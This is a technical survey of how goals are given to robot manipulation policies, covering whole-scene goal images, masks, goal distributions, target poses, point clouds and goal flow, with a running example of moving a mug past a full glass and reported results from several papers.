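# Partial, object-centric and trajectory-sketch specifications of robot goals

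## What a robot goal can say about ends, means and limits

A goal specification is what a person gives a robot to convey the task. It can be a sentence, a photograph, a drawing, a video, or a combination of these. The robot is usually an arm with a two-fingered gripper, working at a table in view of a camera. A learned function called the policy turns camera images and joint-sensor readings into movements. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal specification as input, so one trained network can perform many tasks, and the user switches between them by changing the specification.

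One common input is a whole-scene goal image, which shows how the entire scene should look when the robot has finished. It can specify an arrangement of objects that would take a paragraph to describe. It also specifies many details the user does not care about, and it does not show how the robot should produce the arrangement.

For example, a robot might have to move a mug from the left of a table onto a tray on the right. A full glass of water stands between them, and the robot must not touch it or pass over it. A sheet of paper lies near the tray and can end up anywhere. The mug on the tray is the end, the route and manner of carrying are the means, and the two rules about the glass are limits.

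### Learning from goal pictures

*Learning Latent Plans from Play* (Lynch, Khansari and colleagues, 2019) defines a goal-conditioned policy as π(a | s_c, s_g), the probability of each action a given the current state s_c and the goal state s_g. Training it by imitation requires recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control, each labelled with its goal. Labelling thousands of recordings by hand is slow. Hindsight labelling avoids this work by treating what the robot did as what it was asked to do, so the last frame of a recording becomes the goal image for all the frames before it.

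In reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error from a reward signal. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the trick of using a failed attempt at one goal as a good example for another. The paper gives the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored had the net stood further to the right. In a toy problem where the program must flip n bits to match a target pattern, a standard learner succeeded only up to n = 13. With the trick, it succeeded up to n = 50.

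Imitation needs even less machinery. Lynch and colleagues had people play freely with a simulated arm at a desk with a sliding door, a drawer, a block and three buttons. From the log they cut random windows, averaging 32 time steps or about a second, and took the last observation of each window as s_g. They then trained the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, by minimising

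L = −(1/κ) Σ_t log π(a_t | s_t, s_g)

where κ is the number of steps in the window and the sum runs over those steps. Nobody has to write down what the goal was, and the goal is certain to be reachable, because the robot has just reached it.

Other papers vary the method. *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data* (2020) gives a version with windows of every length between two bounds. *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning* (2019) applies the relabelling to expert demonstrations and reports that the extra examples improve plain imitation. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), a paper on a video-prediction model, uses as a baseline an existing policy retrained with goal images drawn from up to 20 time steps ahead.

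Goal images spread largely because they need no manual labelling. Any frame in a robot log can serve as one, and it is already in the same format as the camera input. At test time, the user can make a new one "simply by taking a picture" (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020, *Rearrangement*).

Hindsight labels specify only the end, though. Lynch and colleagues use the example of a ball beside a cup. A person can place the ball in the cup, toss it in or bounce it in, and all three recordings end in the same goal picture, so the policy has to learn from contradictory actions with the same label. To address this, they add a second learned network that proposes plans, and the robot samples one at random from the ways people got from similar starts to similar ends. This solves the training problem, but the choice between placing and tossing still depends on chance and on the habits of whoever recorded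 the data, because the user has no input for specifying it.

A newer family of systems searches for actions instead of learning a policy. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe a recent one from Meta. A world model, meaning a network that predicts how the scene will change under given actions, forecasts the outcome of many candidate action sequences, and the planner looks for the sequence that minimises

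‖ẑ_{t+H} − z_g‖₁

Here z_g is a numerical encoding of the goal image, ẑ_{t+H} is the predicted encoding of the scene H steps ahead, and the bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two. The sum does not include the frames in between, so a plan that swings the mug over the glass gets the same score as one that goes round it if their last predicted frames look the same.

### The acceptance set

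The following notation makes it possible to compare a picture with very different goal formats. A trajectory τ = (s_0, s_1, …, s_T) is the sequence of states of the robot and the scene at every time step from start to finish. The acceptance set A(g) of a goal specification g is the set of all trajectories that fulfill g.

Andrychowicz and colleagues treat each goal as a test f_g that returns 1 or 0 for a state. The test may require one exact state or only some property of it; in their robot experiments, it returned 1 when an object was within a distance ε of a target point. Batra and colleagues define a set S* of acceptable final states and deliberately leave the states in between unspecified. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe a goal more broadly, as "a set of constraints on one or several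 consecutive states", with image goals as the strict case of a single target point. A set of whole trajectories can represent all of these goals and also include rules about how the robot reaches them.

Different formats restrict different parts of τ:

- For a goal image I, let cam(s) be the picture that the camera would take in state s. Then A(I) = {τ : cam(s_T) = I}. Only the last state matters, and only the part of it that the camera sees.
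- For a path, let grip(s) be the position of the gripper in state s, and γ a curve. Then A(γ) = {τ : grip(s_0), …, grip(s_T) follow γ}. The objects are free, so a gripper that traces the curve without the mug in it qualifies.
- For a prohibition, let F be the set of forbidden states. Then A(F) = {τ : s_t is not in F, for every t}. In the example, F holds every state in which the robot or the mug touches the glass or is above it. A robot that never moves qualifies.

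When a user gives two specifications together and means both, the acceptance set of the pair is the overlap of the two sets.

Real systems work with tolerances rather than exact equality. A yes-or-no set also cannot rank acceptable runs, so the theoretical paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) considers orderings over policies or trajectories as well as sets of acceptable policies. The plain set is mostly enough for comparing goal formats.

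### Too strict and too loose at once

Let U be the set of trajectories that the user would accept. A specification g is over-specified if it rules out a trajectory in U, and under-specified if A(g) contains a trajectory outside U. A whole-scene goal image is usually both. Suppose the user's photograph shows the mug in the middle of the tray, the glass full and in its place, and the paper where it lies now.

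| Course of events | In the user's set U? | In the image's set A(I)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The mug goes round the glass to the middle of the tray | yes | yes |
| The same, but the gripper brushes the paper aside | yes | no |
| The mug goes round the glass to a corner of the tray | yes | no |
| The mug passes over the glass to the middle of the tray | no | yes |
| The gripper pushes the glass away and later puts it back, still full | no | yes |
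| The gripper knocks the glass over | no | no |

The paper is one example of a large class of irrelevant details. *RoboCat* (2023), on a policy for many manipulation tasks, mentions lighting and the positions of distracting objects. The arm is another example, because a photograph that shows it also specifies where it should come to rest. But the photograph does not specify where hidden things should go. Batra and colleagues point out that an object outside the frame may end up anywhere that is also out of view.

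The knocked-over glass resembles a well-known example from writing on AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that such an objective might implicitly express indifference to the vase. A goal image gives the glass some protection because it shows the glass upright, so a run that ends in a puddle fails to match. But it cannot exclude an event that leaves no trace in the last frame, and both rules about the glass concern such events.

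Zholus and colleagues tested in simulation whether their planner could get around a kitchen appliance that blocked the straight line to the target. Models with fewer than 300 million parameters tended to leave the gripper stuck on the wrong side, while larger ones got past. But the appliance was a solid barrier, so a detour was the only way to match the goal picture. The planner has no such reason to go around a glass that the arm can push aside or pass above.

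Instructions in words have a different weakness. "Put the mug on the tray" allows any spot on the tray and any position of the paper, which suits the user, but it doesn't mention the glass. In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) showed people demonstrations of tasks and asked them to write the instruction they would give another person. Some wrote down an action, some an outcome and some only a purpose, and they compressed more as the tasks grew. To measure what an instruction leaves out, Xu and Wu check whether it conveys the action, object and destination of each manipulation. The measure doesn't check for limits, so it would count "put the mug on the tray" as complete even though the glass is missing.

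*Robotic Task Generalization via Hindsight Trajectory Sketches* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the RT-Trajectory policy, sorts goal formats along two axes. One runs from under-specified to over-specified, and the other separates formats that describe only the end state from those that describe every state on the way. Gu and colleagues call language under-specified on the end state, because many final scenes count as "pick can", and goal images over-specified, because they include irrelevant background pixels. A full video over-specifies the whole trajectory. Their own format, a rough curve on the camera image that shows the gripper's path, is meant to fall between under- and over-specification.

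The axes are useful, but a single position on the first axis doesn't show that the goal image in the example is too strict about the paper and too loose about the glass. Prohibitions also fit the axes poorly, because a prohibition applies to every state of the trajectory without describing any of them.

### Effort and enforcement

A format's acceptance sets determine what it conveys about the end, the means and the limits. Whether the format is useful also depends on who supplies the specification, how much effort that takes, and what makes the robot follow it.

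Someone must put the mug on the tray before photographing it as a goal image. Zholus and colleagues recorded their goal images by running the robot through a predefined motion and placing the object by hand where the gripper could hold it. Gu and colleagues trained a goal-image policy for comparison and took its test images from the last step of earlier robot runs in the same scenes. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, object that the user must obtain the picture before the robot can act, and that a task with several stages needs a separate picture for each.

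In the pick-and-place trials in *V-JEPA 2*, the researchers supplied two intermediate images as well as the final one. The first showed the object in the gripper and the second showed it near its destination. The planner worked towards the three images in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 time steps, so the images constrained three states of the trajectory instead of one. A picture of the mug halfway along a safe detour would help to steer the robot round the glass, but would not constrain its path between pictures. Li and colleagues let the user write a sentence instead of supplying images, and their planner compares it with predicted video in an encoding shared by video and text. In a simulated test, this method solved 87% of 288 tasks with unfamiliar instructions and images. The user no longer has to stage scenes for goal images, but words describe the goal less precisely.

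As for enforcement, neither a goal-conditioned policy nor a planner of this kind checks whether a trajectory lies in the acceptance set. The policy has learned which actions tended to precede similar pictures. The planner reduces a distance to which the mug, the glass and the paper can all contribute, so a displaced sheet of paper makes a plan score worse without disqualifying it. Even the end comes without a guarantee. Given one final goal image, the largest RoboJEPA model succeeded in 67% of grasping trials on a real robot, 50% of lifting trials and 27% of pick-and-place trials. (A policy called π0.5, which takes its instructions as text, managed 5%, 0% and 53%. Zholus and colleagues offer those figures as context only, because the systems differ in training as well as in goal format.)

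A hint is an input that only makes some behaviour more likely, while a binding constraint is a condition that some part of the system enforces whatever action the policy outputs. Goal images act as hints in all of these systems. Gu and colleagues similarly describe their policy as making its best effort to follow the drawn curve, and they note that a user may want stricter enforcement near fragile objects. A hint is enough for the mug's position on the tray, where a near miss matters little. The rules about the glass need a binding constraint, but a picture of the finished table contains no rule to enforce.

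## Partial goals: masks and images that leave regions unspecified

A user can loosen a whole-scene goal image by marking the parts of it that matter. The marking is a mask: an image of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel that counts and a 0 at every other. With o for the camera's current image, g for the goal image and M for the mask, the masked distance is

‖M ⊙ (o − g)‖

where ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. Wherever M is 0, the difference between o and g drops out.

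Suppose that each pixel that differs from the goal image adds 1 to the distance. A run that puts the mug on the tray but brushes the paper aside changes 600 pixels, so its distance is 600. A run that leaves the paper untouched but puts the mug in the wrong place has a distance of 200, from 100 pixels where the mug should be and 100 where it stands instead. A planner that minimises distance over the whole image therefore selects the failed run. If a mask limits the distance to the pixels the mug covers in the goal image, the successful run has a distance of 0 and the failed run has a distance of 100.

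*Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) reports that a planner using whole-image distance often moves the arm to its place in the goal image but leaves smaller objects out of place, because the arm and its shadows take up much of the picture.

The acceptance set for an image I with mask M is A(I, M) = {τ : M ⊙ cam(s_T) = M ⊙ I}. Any trajectory that matches the whole image also matches the part the mask selects, so A(I, M) contains A(I). A mask can therefore correct over-specification but not under-specification. The run in which the mug passes over the glass still qualifies. If the mask selects only the mug, the run in which the gripper knocks the glass over also qualifies, although the whole-scene image had excluded it.

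### What may happen outside the mask

The masked distance treats the rest of the image as free to change, but a user who masks the mug might mean something else.

- If the rest is free to change, the acceptance set is A(I, M) as above.
- If the rest should stay as it was, the pixels outside the mask must also match the picture from the start: (1 − M) ⊙ cam(s_T) = (1 − M) ⊙ cam(s_0). The mask then has to cover the mug's old place as well as its new one, because the mug has to leave the old one.
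- If the rest is unknown, the user does have wishes about it, and the robot has to infer them from other evidence, such as examples of the finished task.

The table shows which runs each reading accepts when the mask covers the mug but not the glass or the paper. The mug ends up on the tray in all three runs.

| Course of events | User | Free to change | Left as it was | Inferred from examples of the end |
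| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The gripper brushes the paper aside | yes | yes | no | yes, if the paper's place varies between examples |
| The gripper knocks the glass over | no | yes | no | no, if the glass is upright in all of them |
| The mug passes over the glass | no | yes | yes | yes |

A user who thinks of the glass can include it in the mask, so that the goal requires the glass to end upright but leaves the paper unconstrained. How unmasked regions are interpreted matters most for things the user did not think of. Sketches are ambiguous in the same way, because a user may leave out an object that is unimportant or one that is merely tedious to draw.

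### Dynamic object masks

Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, use a mask without a goal image. Their mask marks the target object in the robot's current view, and the basic task is to bring the gripper to it. A camera near the gripper supplies a new picture at every time step, and a detector finds a rectangle around the target. The system turns this into a one-channel image, white inside the rectangle and black outside. In simulation, the rectangle can come from the object's true position. Otherwise it comes from colour filtering, or from Detic or Grounding DINO, two pretrained detectors that find objects from a written description. With these detectors the user just names the object. (A vision-language model could also choose it, given a vaguer instruction.)

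The mask is added to the camera image as a fourth channel, alongside red, green and blue. The policy receives the three latest images, stacked into a 90 × 160 × 12 array, along with the arm's joint positions and its last action. As the arm moves, the mask's white rectangle shifts and grows, which gives the policy the target's direction and a measure of progress. The policy network does not have to recognise the object.

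The growth of the rectangle can also serve as the reward. If R′ is the share of the image that is white, then

R_mask = 2 / (1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1

The reward is about 0.10 when the target fills 2% of the image, 0.46 when it fills 10%, and 0.99 when it fills 50%. The reward rises fastest when R′ is small, so moving the arm closer increases it noticeably even when the target is far away. This reward assumes that the camera moves with the robot.

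Shahriar and colleagues trained simulated Franka and UR10e arms to reach one of several objects on a table. They used 15 everyday objects for training and held back 5 for testing. To isolate the goal format, they gave every policy the same reward, based on the true distance to the target. They compared the mask with these alternatives:

- a one-hot code, which is a list of 20 zeros with a single 1 in the place that stands for the object
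- the object's 3D position
- a CLIP embedding, which is a list of 512 numbers that a pretrained network computes from a text description
- a close-up picture of the target

Across 5,500 trials per format, policies given masks came within 10 cm of the target 99.9% of the time, for both familiar and new objects. Policies given the 3D position did so 98.9% of the time for familiar objects and 98.8% for new ones. Policies given the other formats learned poorly. Masks and 3D positions both gave near-perfect results in this test, but masks are more practical because a real robot can get them from an ordinary colour camera, whereas 3D positions require depth sensing.

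In a navigation test, a wheeled robot had to drive to coloured stickers on the walls of an arena. When the sticker was out of view, there was nothing to mask, so the robot had to turn until it found the sticker. It performed slightly worse than a version that always received the sticker's position.

In an earlier simulated study, *Versatile and Generalizable Manipulation via Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Grounded Object Detection*, Wang, Bellinger and colleagues (2025) compared perfect masks from the simulator with masks from a detector, which can be wrong. They counted a touch by one side of the gripper as a successful grasp. With perfect masks, the arm succeeded 89% of the time on training objects and 90% on new ones. With a generic picture of the object as the goal, it succeeded 62% and 28% of the time. The policy had apparently learned to recognise its five training pictures,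 with little ability to match a new picture to the scene. When Grounding DINO made the masks, success on new objects fell from 82% with the target alone on the table to 79% with one other object and 67% with two, with each extra object giving the detector another chance to mark the wrong thing.

The choice of detector also mattered on real arms. Shahriar and colleagues trained a UR10e policy in simulation and ran it on the physical arm with masks from Grounding DINO. It came within 15 cm of the target in 96% of 25 trials with familiar objects, and in 92% of trials with each of two sets that included new ones. They also trained a Franka arm from scratch on real hardware, with mask size as the reward. It learned to reach four stationary objects in 60,000 steps with Detic, but failed with Grounding DINO. The reward depends on the detector's rectangle whether or not the user's object is inside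 it, so the policy pursued the white pixels produced by false detections.

Picking up an object required more than a mask, so Shahriar and colleagues added touch signals and separate reward terms for contact and for lifting the object 30 cm. They gave the mask reward only when the target's mask lay in the region between the gripper's fingers. Nine of eleven training runs then exceeded 90% success, compared with two of eleven for policies given the target's 3D position and a distance reward. The two sets of runs differed in reward as well as goal format. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the failures to the distance reward, which they say gave the arm no incentive to line up its fingers with the object.

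They acknowledge that the mask alone teaches a policy to reach for an object, not a general manipulation skill. The rectangular mask also omits the object's finer features, so it cannot direct the gripper to a cup's handle instead of its middle. Masks that followed the object's outline did slightly worse in their experiments, perhaps because they generalised less well.

A dynamic mask would bring the gripper to the mug but would not specify anything about the tray, since everything outside the rectangle is free to change. The camera image shows the glass, but no term in the reward depends on it. The mask reward used in training also subtracts 1 at every time step, so a detour around the glass would lower the total.

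### Designated pixels

Specifying a small part of the image is an older idea. *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (Finn and Levine, 2016) describes a system in which the user selects a pixel on an object and its destination. Two pixels at opposite ends of an object, with opposite destinations, specify a rotation. A network trained on 50,000 recorded pushes predicts where the chosen pixels will move under candidate actions, and the planner picks the actions most likely to bring them to their destinations. In a set of pushing tasks, this reduced the average distance to the destination from 5.10 pixels to 2.52, in images 64 pixels wide. Simply moving the gripper in the desired direction reduced it to 3.19.

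Every pixel that the user does not select is free to change. Ebert and colleagues consider this an advantage in cluttered scenes, because distractors do not affect the plan. To keep an object in place, the user selects the same pixel on it as both start and destination, and repeats this for each object that should not move.

Finn and Levine had tried a similar task, in which the robot had to avoid moving a can. When the arm passed in front of the can, the estimated pixel position shifted, and the arm later bumped into the can. Ebert and colleagues changed the prediction network so that it could recover objects that the arm had hidden. They tested it on eight arrangements in which the robot had to push one object while keeping another still. The pushed object ended up 10.6 pixels closer to its destination on average, and the other object drifted 1.5 pixels. With the older network, the pushed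 object ended up only 0.83 pixels closer.

The planner in these tests minimises

c = Σ_t E‖d_t − d_g‖

where d_t is the predicted position of a selected pixel at step t, d_g is its destination, and E denotes the average over the network's uncertainty. For several pixels, the planner adds their costs together. Because the sum runs over every predicted step, pushing the glass away and putting it back costs something, which a comparison of final images would miss. But the costs of the mug and the glass go into one total, so a small shove to the glass can pay for itself if it gets the mug to the tray sooner. Carrying the mug over the glass without touching it costs nothing extra.

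### Goal distributions as soft masks

Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, replace the single goal state with a probability distribution over states and reward the policy for reaching likely ones. With a Gaussian distribution, the reward in state s is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

The mean μ is the typical finished state. The covariance matrix Σ describes how much each state feature may vary and which features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's squared error by that feature's variance, adds up the results, and multiplies the total by −½.

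The inverse covariance thus works as a soft mask. Unlike a hard mask, which gives every feature a weight of 0 or 1, it also allows any weight in between. Suppose that, across finished scenes, the mug's position along the table has a standard deviation of 1 cm and the paper's has one of 20 cm. The penalty for a 10 cm error is ½ × 10²/1² = 50 for the mug and ½ × 10²/20² = 0.125 for the paper. The off-diagonal entries of Σ can also relate features to each other, for example when the mug has to be near a tray that may itself move.

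A user could set μ and Σ by hand, but Nasiriany and colleagues estimate them from 30 to 50 examples of the finished task. Unspecified features are therefore treated as unknown, and the robot infers which ones matter. They set entries of Σ⁻¹ smaller than 0.25 to zero, so weak preferences are dropped entirely. In one simulated test, an arm had to put a red object in a box and ignore three others. The resulting policy got about as close to the goal as one trained on the true reward. For tasks specified by images, they first use a learned network to compress each image into a short list of numbers, because setting a Gaussian over raw pixels by hand would be impractical.

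Whether the policy avoids moving the glass depends on the examples. If the glass stands in the same place in all of them, the variance of its position is small and the policy is penalized for moving it. If the user happened to shift it between examples, the policy will treat it like the paper. The outcome also depends on which features the state includes. The states in these simulations list the positions of objects, so a glass lying on its side in the right place could count as correct.

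Ebert and colleagues also infer goals from examples, but need only five. Their classifier estimates whether an image shows success, and they first train it on many other tasks so that it learns what tends to matter. In those training images the arm is in random positions, and about a third contain randomly placed distractor objects. A classifier trained this way would probably treat the glass as another distractor.

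### A reference image, a mask and a relative pose

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Aim My Robot*, use a mask to identify an object and add numbers for what the mask leaves out. Their system drives a mobile robot to an exact position beside an object, for example so that it can open a dishwasher. The goal is

G = {I_R, M, C}, where C = {S, d, θ}

I_R is a reference image from the robot's memory or recent view, M marks the object in it, and C gives the approach side S, the distance d and the angle θ. The side most visible in the reference image counts as the front. The robot does not need to reproduce the reference image, because it does not show the final view. The pixels outside the mask are context for finding the object.

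Meng and colleagues trained the policy to imitate 500,000 simulated trajectories from a motion planner. Its median error on unseen objects was 3 cm and 1°. In a real kitchen, the better of two versions came within a metre of the goal in 17 of 18 runs. Its mean error in those runs was 2 to 3 cm for four of the six objects and 8 to 9 cm for the sink and a cup. The robot sometimes went to the wrong object when several in the scene looked alike, or to the wrong side when the reference image showed the object from a corner and no side was clearly the front.

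Nothing in G concerns obstacles. The policy avoids them because the planner's trajectories did, and it relies on depth images, a laser scanner and the robot's radius to detect and clear them. In simulation, the collision rate rose from 3.8 to 25.6 without the laser scanner and to 26.2 without the radius. The policy therefore tends to avoid a vase on the floor even if the user never mentions it. But the user has no way to tell the robot that it may nudge a cardboard box aside, or that it must stay half a metre away from the vase.

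## Target point clouds and object poses

Distances and angles can also specify where an object should end up. A rigid object's pose consists of its position and its orientation, each described by three numbers. A user can give a target pose for the mug and say nothing about the paper or the glass.

Batra and colleagues list five kinds of goal for a robot that has to rearrange a scene:

- A geometric goal specifies how an object should move. It can give the object's new centre of mass, a box around its new place, or its full pose.
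- An image goal shows the finished scene in one or more pictures.
- A language goal describes the finished scene in words.
- An experience goal lets the robot explore the finished scene in advance, such as a clean kitchen that it will later have to restore.
- A predicate goal lists conditions that must hold, such as a plate being on a table.

A geometric goal may cover only some of the objects. A goal image leaves the goal ambiguous for objects outside the frame, and it can fail to show that one object belongs inside another. Pictures from several well-chosen viewpoints would reduce the ambiguity. A pose avoids it, because the user can give coordinates for a place that no camera sees, such as the back of a cupboard.

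A target point cloud is another way to specify a pose. A point cloud is a set of 3D points on the surfaces of a scene, usually measured with depth cameras. The target cloud contains the points where the object's surface should be at the end.

### Goal flow

*HACMan* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot that pushes, tips and flips objects into a target pose without grasping them. For each action, the policy chooses a point on the object to touch and a short movement for the gripper to make after contact.

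The goal is an arrow for every point on the object. If x_i is a point's present position and x'_i is the position of the same point in the target cloud, the arrow is

Δx_i = x'_i − x_i

Zhou and colleagues call these arrows the goal flow. If the mug has to slide 30 cm to the right, all its arrows are 30 cm long and point right. If it also has to turn, the arrows differ from one part of the mug to another.

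The policy receives the point cloud with an arrow attached to each point, along with a label that separates the object from the background. Background points get arrows of length zero. The reward after each action is the negative average length of the object's arrows:

r_t = −(1/N) Σ_i ‖Δx_i‖

where N is the number of points on the object. This saves the designers from deciding how many centimetres of misplacement are as bad as one degree of rotation. An attempt succeeds when the average length falls below 3 cm within ten actions. Leaving the time limit aside, the acceptance set is therefore

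A(g) = {τ : (1/N) Σ_i ‖x'_i − x_i(s_T)‖ < 3 cm}

where x_i(s_T) is the position of point i in the final state.

Zhou and colleagues trained the policy in simulation on 32 objects, each about 10 cm along its longest side. To get physically stable goals, they dropped each object into a bin 100 times and recorded how it came to rest. The policy succeeded 83% of the time on the training objects, 89% on seven new objects from familiar categories, and 83% on five objects from new categories. Allowing 30 actions instead of 10 raised success on the new categories to 95%.

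They also trained policies with two other goal inputs. One policy received the target cloud appended to the current cloud, with a label to tell the two apart. The other received the required movement and rotation as a list of seven numbers. The table gives success rates on training objects.

| Task | Goal flow | Seven numbers | Appended target cloud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cube, sliding only | 100% | 100% | 99% |
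| One cube, any stable pose | 100% | 99% | 18% |
| Cylindrical objects, any stable pose | 88% | 63% | 22% |
| All training objects, any stable pose | 85% | 81% | 15% |

With an appended cloud, the network has to infer which target point corresponds to which point on the object. The seven numbers and the arrows both require that matching to be done beforehand. On the full set of objects, the seven numbers do almost as well as the arrows, so most of the improvement over the appended cloud seems to come from doing the matching in advance.

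In simulation, the matching is exact because the program knows both poses. On a real robot, Zhou and colleagues estimated the matching at every step by point-cloud registration, which searches for the shift and rotation that best align one cloud with another. Their software first searched for a rough alignment, then refined it by repeatedly pairing nearby points. It compared shapes but ignored colours.

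The policy, transferred from simulation without further training, succeeded in 100 of 200 real trials with ten new objects. It reached 70% of the goals that only required sliding or turning the object on the table, and 40% of those that required tipping it over or standing it up. According to the registration software, the robot succeeded in 122 trials, but in 22 of these the alignment was badly wrong. One red bottle accounted for nine of the 22. These errors also end attempts early, because the robot stops as soon as the software reports success.

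### Symmetric objects

Goal flow tracks individual points, which causes trouble with objects that look the same after a turn. Take a round cup without a handle, with a radius r of 4 cm. Suppose that it stands exactly where the user wants it but has turned by 90° around its vertical axis. It looks the same as in the target, yet each point on its side is

2r sin(45°) ≈ 5.7 cm

from its target position. If the cloud covers only the side of the cup, the average arrow is also 5.7 cm long, so the attempt fails. The goal requires a turn that the user never wanted and could not see.

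For a turn of θ, the distance is 2r sin(θ/2), which exceeds 3 cm once θ is above about 44°. A policy that put the cup in the right place at a random angle would therefore fail about three times out of four. The 3 cm threshold can also be too loose. If a thin rod 10 cm long has its centre in the right place, its points are on average 5 sin(θ/2) cm from their targets, so the rod could be rotated more than 70° from the target orientation and still pass.

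Registration by shape doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the cup's surface aligns equally well at every angle. The arrows therefore depend on which alignment the software happens to find.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *HACMan++*, which extended the system to grasp objects and carry them between two bins. Their policy succeeded in 73% of 240 real-world trials. But only two of the six test objects, a toy car and a piece of cardboard, had goals that included an orientation. The cup, bowl, tennis ball and Rubik's cube had position-only goals because their shapes are symmetric. The policy succeeded in 65% of trials with the first two objects and 78% with the other four.

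Dropping orientation from the goal works for the tennis ball but not for the cup, because a cup lying on its side in the right place would also meet the goal. The user wants the cup upright, at any angle around its vertical axis. To express this, a system could compute the average distance for every such angle and keep the smallest. Someone would have to tell the system which rotations don't matter, because the object's shape alone may not determine that. For example, a user may want the printed side of a round tin to face forward.

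### Comparing clouds without matching points

Dighe and Dantu (2026), in *Rotation-Aware Point-Cloud Embeddings for Vision-Based In-Hand Reorientation*, avoid registration by changing how the network encodes a cloud. Their task is to turn an object within a simulated robot hand until it reaches a target orientation. They train an encoder φ that converts each coloured point cloud P into 128 numbers. For two clouds of the same object, the training minimises

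(‖φ(P₁) − φ(P₂)‖ − angle(q₁, q₂))²

where q₁ and q₂ are the object's two orientations and the angle is the smallest rotation that takes one to the other. The distance between two encodings then approximates how far the object still has to turn. The policy receives the encodings of the current and target clouds, the centres of both clouds, and readings from the hand.

Dighe and Dantu trained a separate policy for each of four objects: a peach, a pear, a Rubik's cube and a tuna can. Each policy reached the target orientation in 100 out of 100 trials. Policies that used goal flow also scored 100 on every object when the simulator supplied exact arrows, but only 22 to 37 when the arrows came from registration. Policies that relied on a pose estimator scored between 33 and 58. The hand hides part of the object from the cameras, which makes both registration and pose estimation harder. All tests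 were in simulation, and they chose objects that a policy with access to the true pose could learn to turn reliably.

Their encoder also has difficulty with symmetry. Two orientations that produce identical clouds must have identical encodings, but the training target is a nonzero distance between them. Dighe and Dantu found that for a clamp, a pair of scissors and a marker pen, some rotations around different axes changed the encoding in almost the same direction. Colour can help to tell such orientations apart, but it does not help a user who doesn't care about the difference, because the goal is still a single orientation.

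Ropes, cloth and sand have no single pose, so a target point cloud is a more natural goal for them. *DefFlow* (Singh, Orozco and colleagues, 2026) gives the policy the target cloud directly, together with the points of the current scene and the gripper. The network predicts arrows that show how the object and gripper points will move over the next few time steps, whereas HACMan's arrows run all the way to the goal. The system then calculates the joint positions that would move the gripper as predicted.

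Singh and colleagues trained the network on nearly 7,000 simulated tasks. Scripts combined random grasps, drags and sweeps, and hindsight labelling turned the object's final shape into the goal. The robot succeeded in draping a cloth over a solid object in 49% of trials, compared with 33% for the best alternative and 32% for a version that learned to predict only the gripper's motion. For sand, the overlap between the final and target shapes was 64%, against 59% for the best alternative. For rope, the success rate was more than double that of the next best method. They also ran the policies on a real arm, which hung a rope on a stand and shaped sand into letters, but they present these runs as demonstrations, without success rates.

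For rope and cloth, they measure how far each simulated particle is from its own target, so the symmetry problem returns. If a straight 40 cm rope ends up in the right place but reversed, its particles are on average 20 cm from their targets, even though the user may not mind which end is which.

Singh and colleagues compare piles of sand without matching individual grains, because grains can change places without changing the shape of the pile. One of their measures, the Chamfer distance, compares each point with the nearest point in the other cloud. This would also work for the handleless cup, since turning it leaves the distance close to zero. It would work less well for a mug whose handle points the wrong way. If the handle sticks out 3 cm, its points are at most about 3 cm from the wall of the target mug. If a tenth of the mug's points are on the handle, the average distance is at most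 about 0.3 cm, and the mug would easily pass a 3 cm test.

DefFlow also helps explain HACMan's poor results with appended clouds. Singh and colleagues supply the target cloud in much the same form, as do Dighe and Dantu in a comparison policy that scored 100 on all four objects. Those two policies learned from recorded motions or another policy's actions, while HACMan's learned from reward alone. The appended cloud seems to contain enough information to act on, but reward alone does little to teach the network to use it.

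### Other objects, route, force and tolerance

A target pose for the mug, like a mask that covers only the mug, does not constrain the paper or the glass. When Zhou and colleagues tested their policy in bins, its success rate fell from 83% with no obstacles to 77% with one and 58% with five. The policy tended to push obstacles aside. Although the obstacles' arrows had length zero, the reward counted only the points on the target object, so it did not directly penalize moving an obstacle.

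Batra and colleagues argue that a robot should not get credit for placing the right objects if it disrupts the rest of the scene. They propose a "do no harm" test that a run must pass to score above zero. A simple version checks that the other objects have not moved. Stricter versions could limit the acceleration of those objects or the force on them. The test is part of the scoring but not of the pose goal given to the robot. A version that compares only starting and final positions would miss a push that the robot later undoes, as would a goal image.

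The target also leaves the route unspecified. Like the mask reward, HACMan's reward penalizes every additional action, so the policy has a reason to take a detour only when it helps to reach the target. For example, the policy learned to push an object away from its destination when that made a later flip possible.

A pose also doesn't specify how the robot should touch the object. Zhou and colleagues show their robot standing a mug upright by pushing its edge and letting momentum complete the movement, which would be a poor method for a fragile mug. With HACMan++, the robot can grasp the mug, but it chooses between grasping and poking according to expected reward, and the goal cannot include an instruction to hold the handle.

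A target pose doesn't specify how close the object must get to it. Batra and colleagues point out that a book may be acceptable anywhere on a table, whereas a flower has to go into a narrow vase, so they recommend a separate threshold for each object. A user might also want different tolerances in different directions, which the covariance matrix in *DisCo RL* could express.

### How a user could supply a pose

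Few people could write down a mug's orientation as numbers. For their real-robot tests, Zhou and colleagues put each object into its target pose by hand and recorded it with several depth cameras, ten times per object. Jiang and colleagues did the same four times per object. This takes as much staging as photographing a goal image, except that the rest of the table can be in any state, because only the object's points go into the goal. In simulation, Dighe and Dantu made target clouds by rotating a 3D model of the object. A user with such a model could do the same on a screen.

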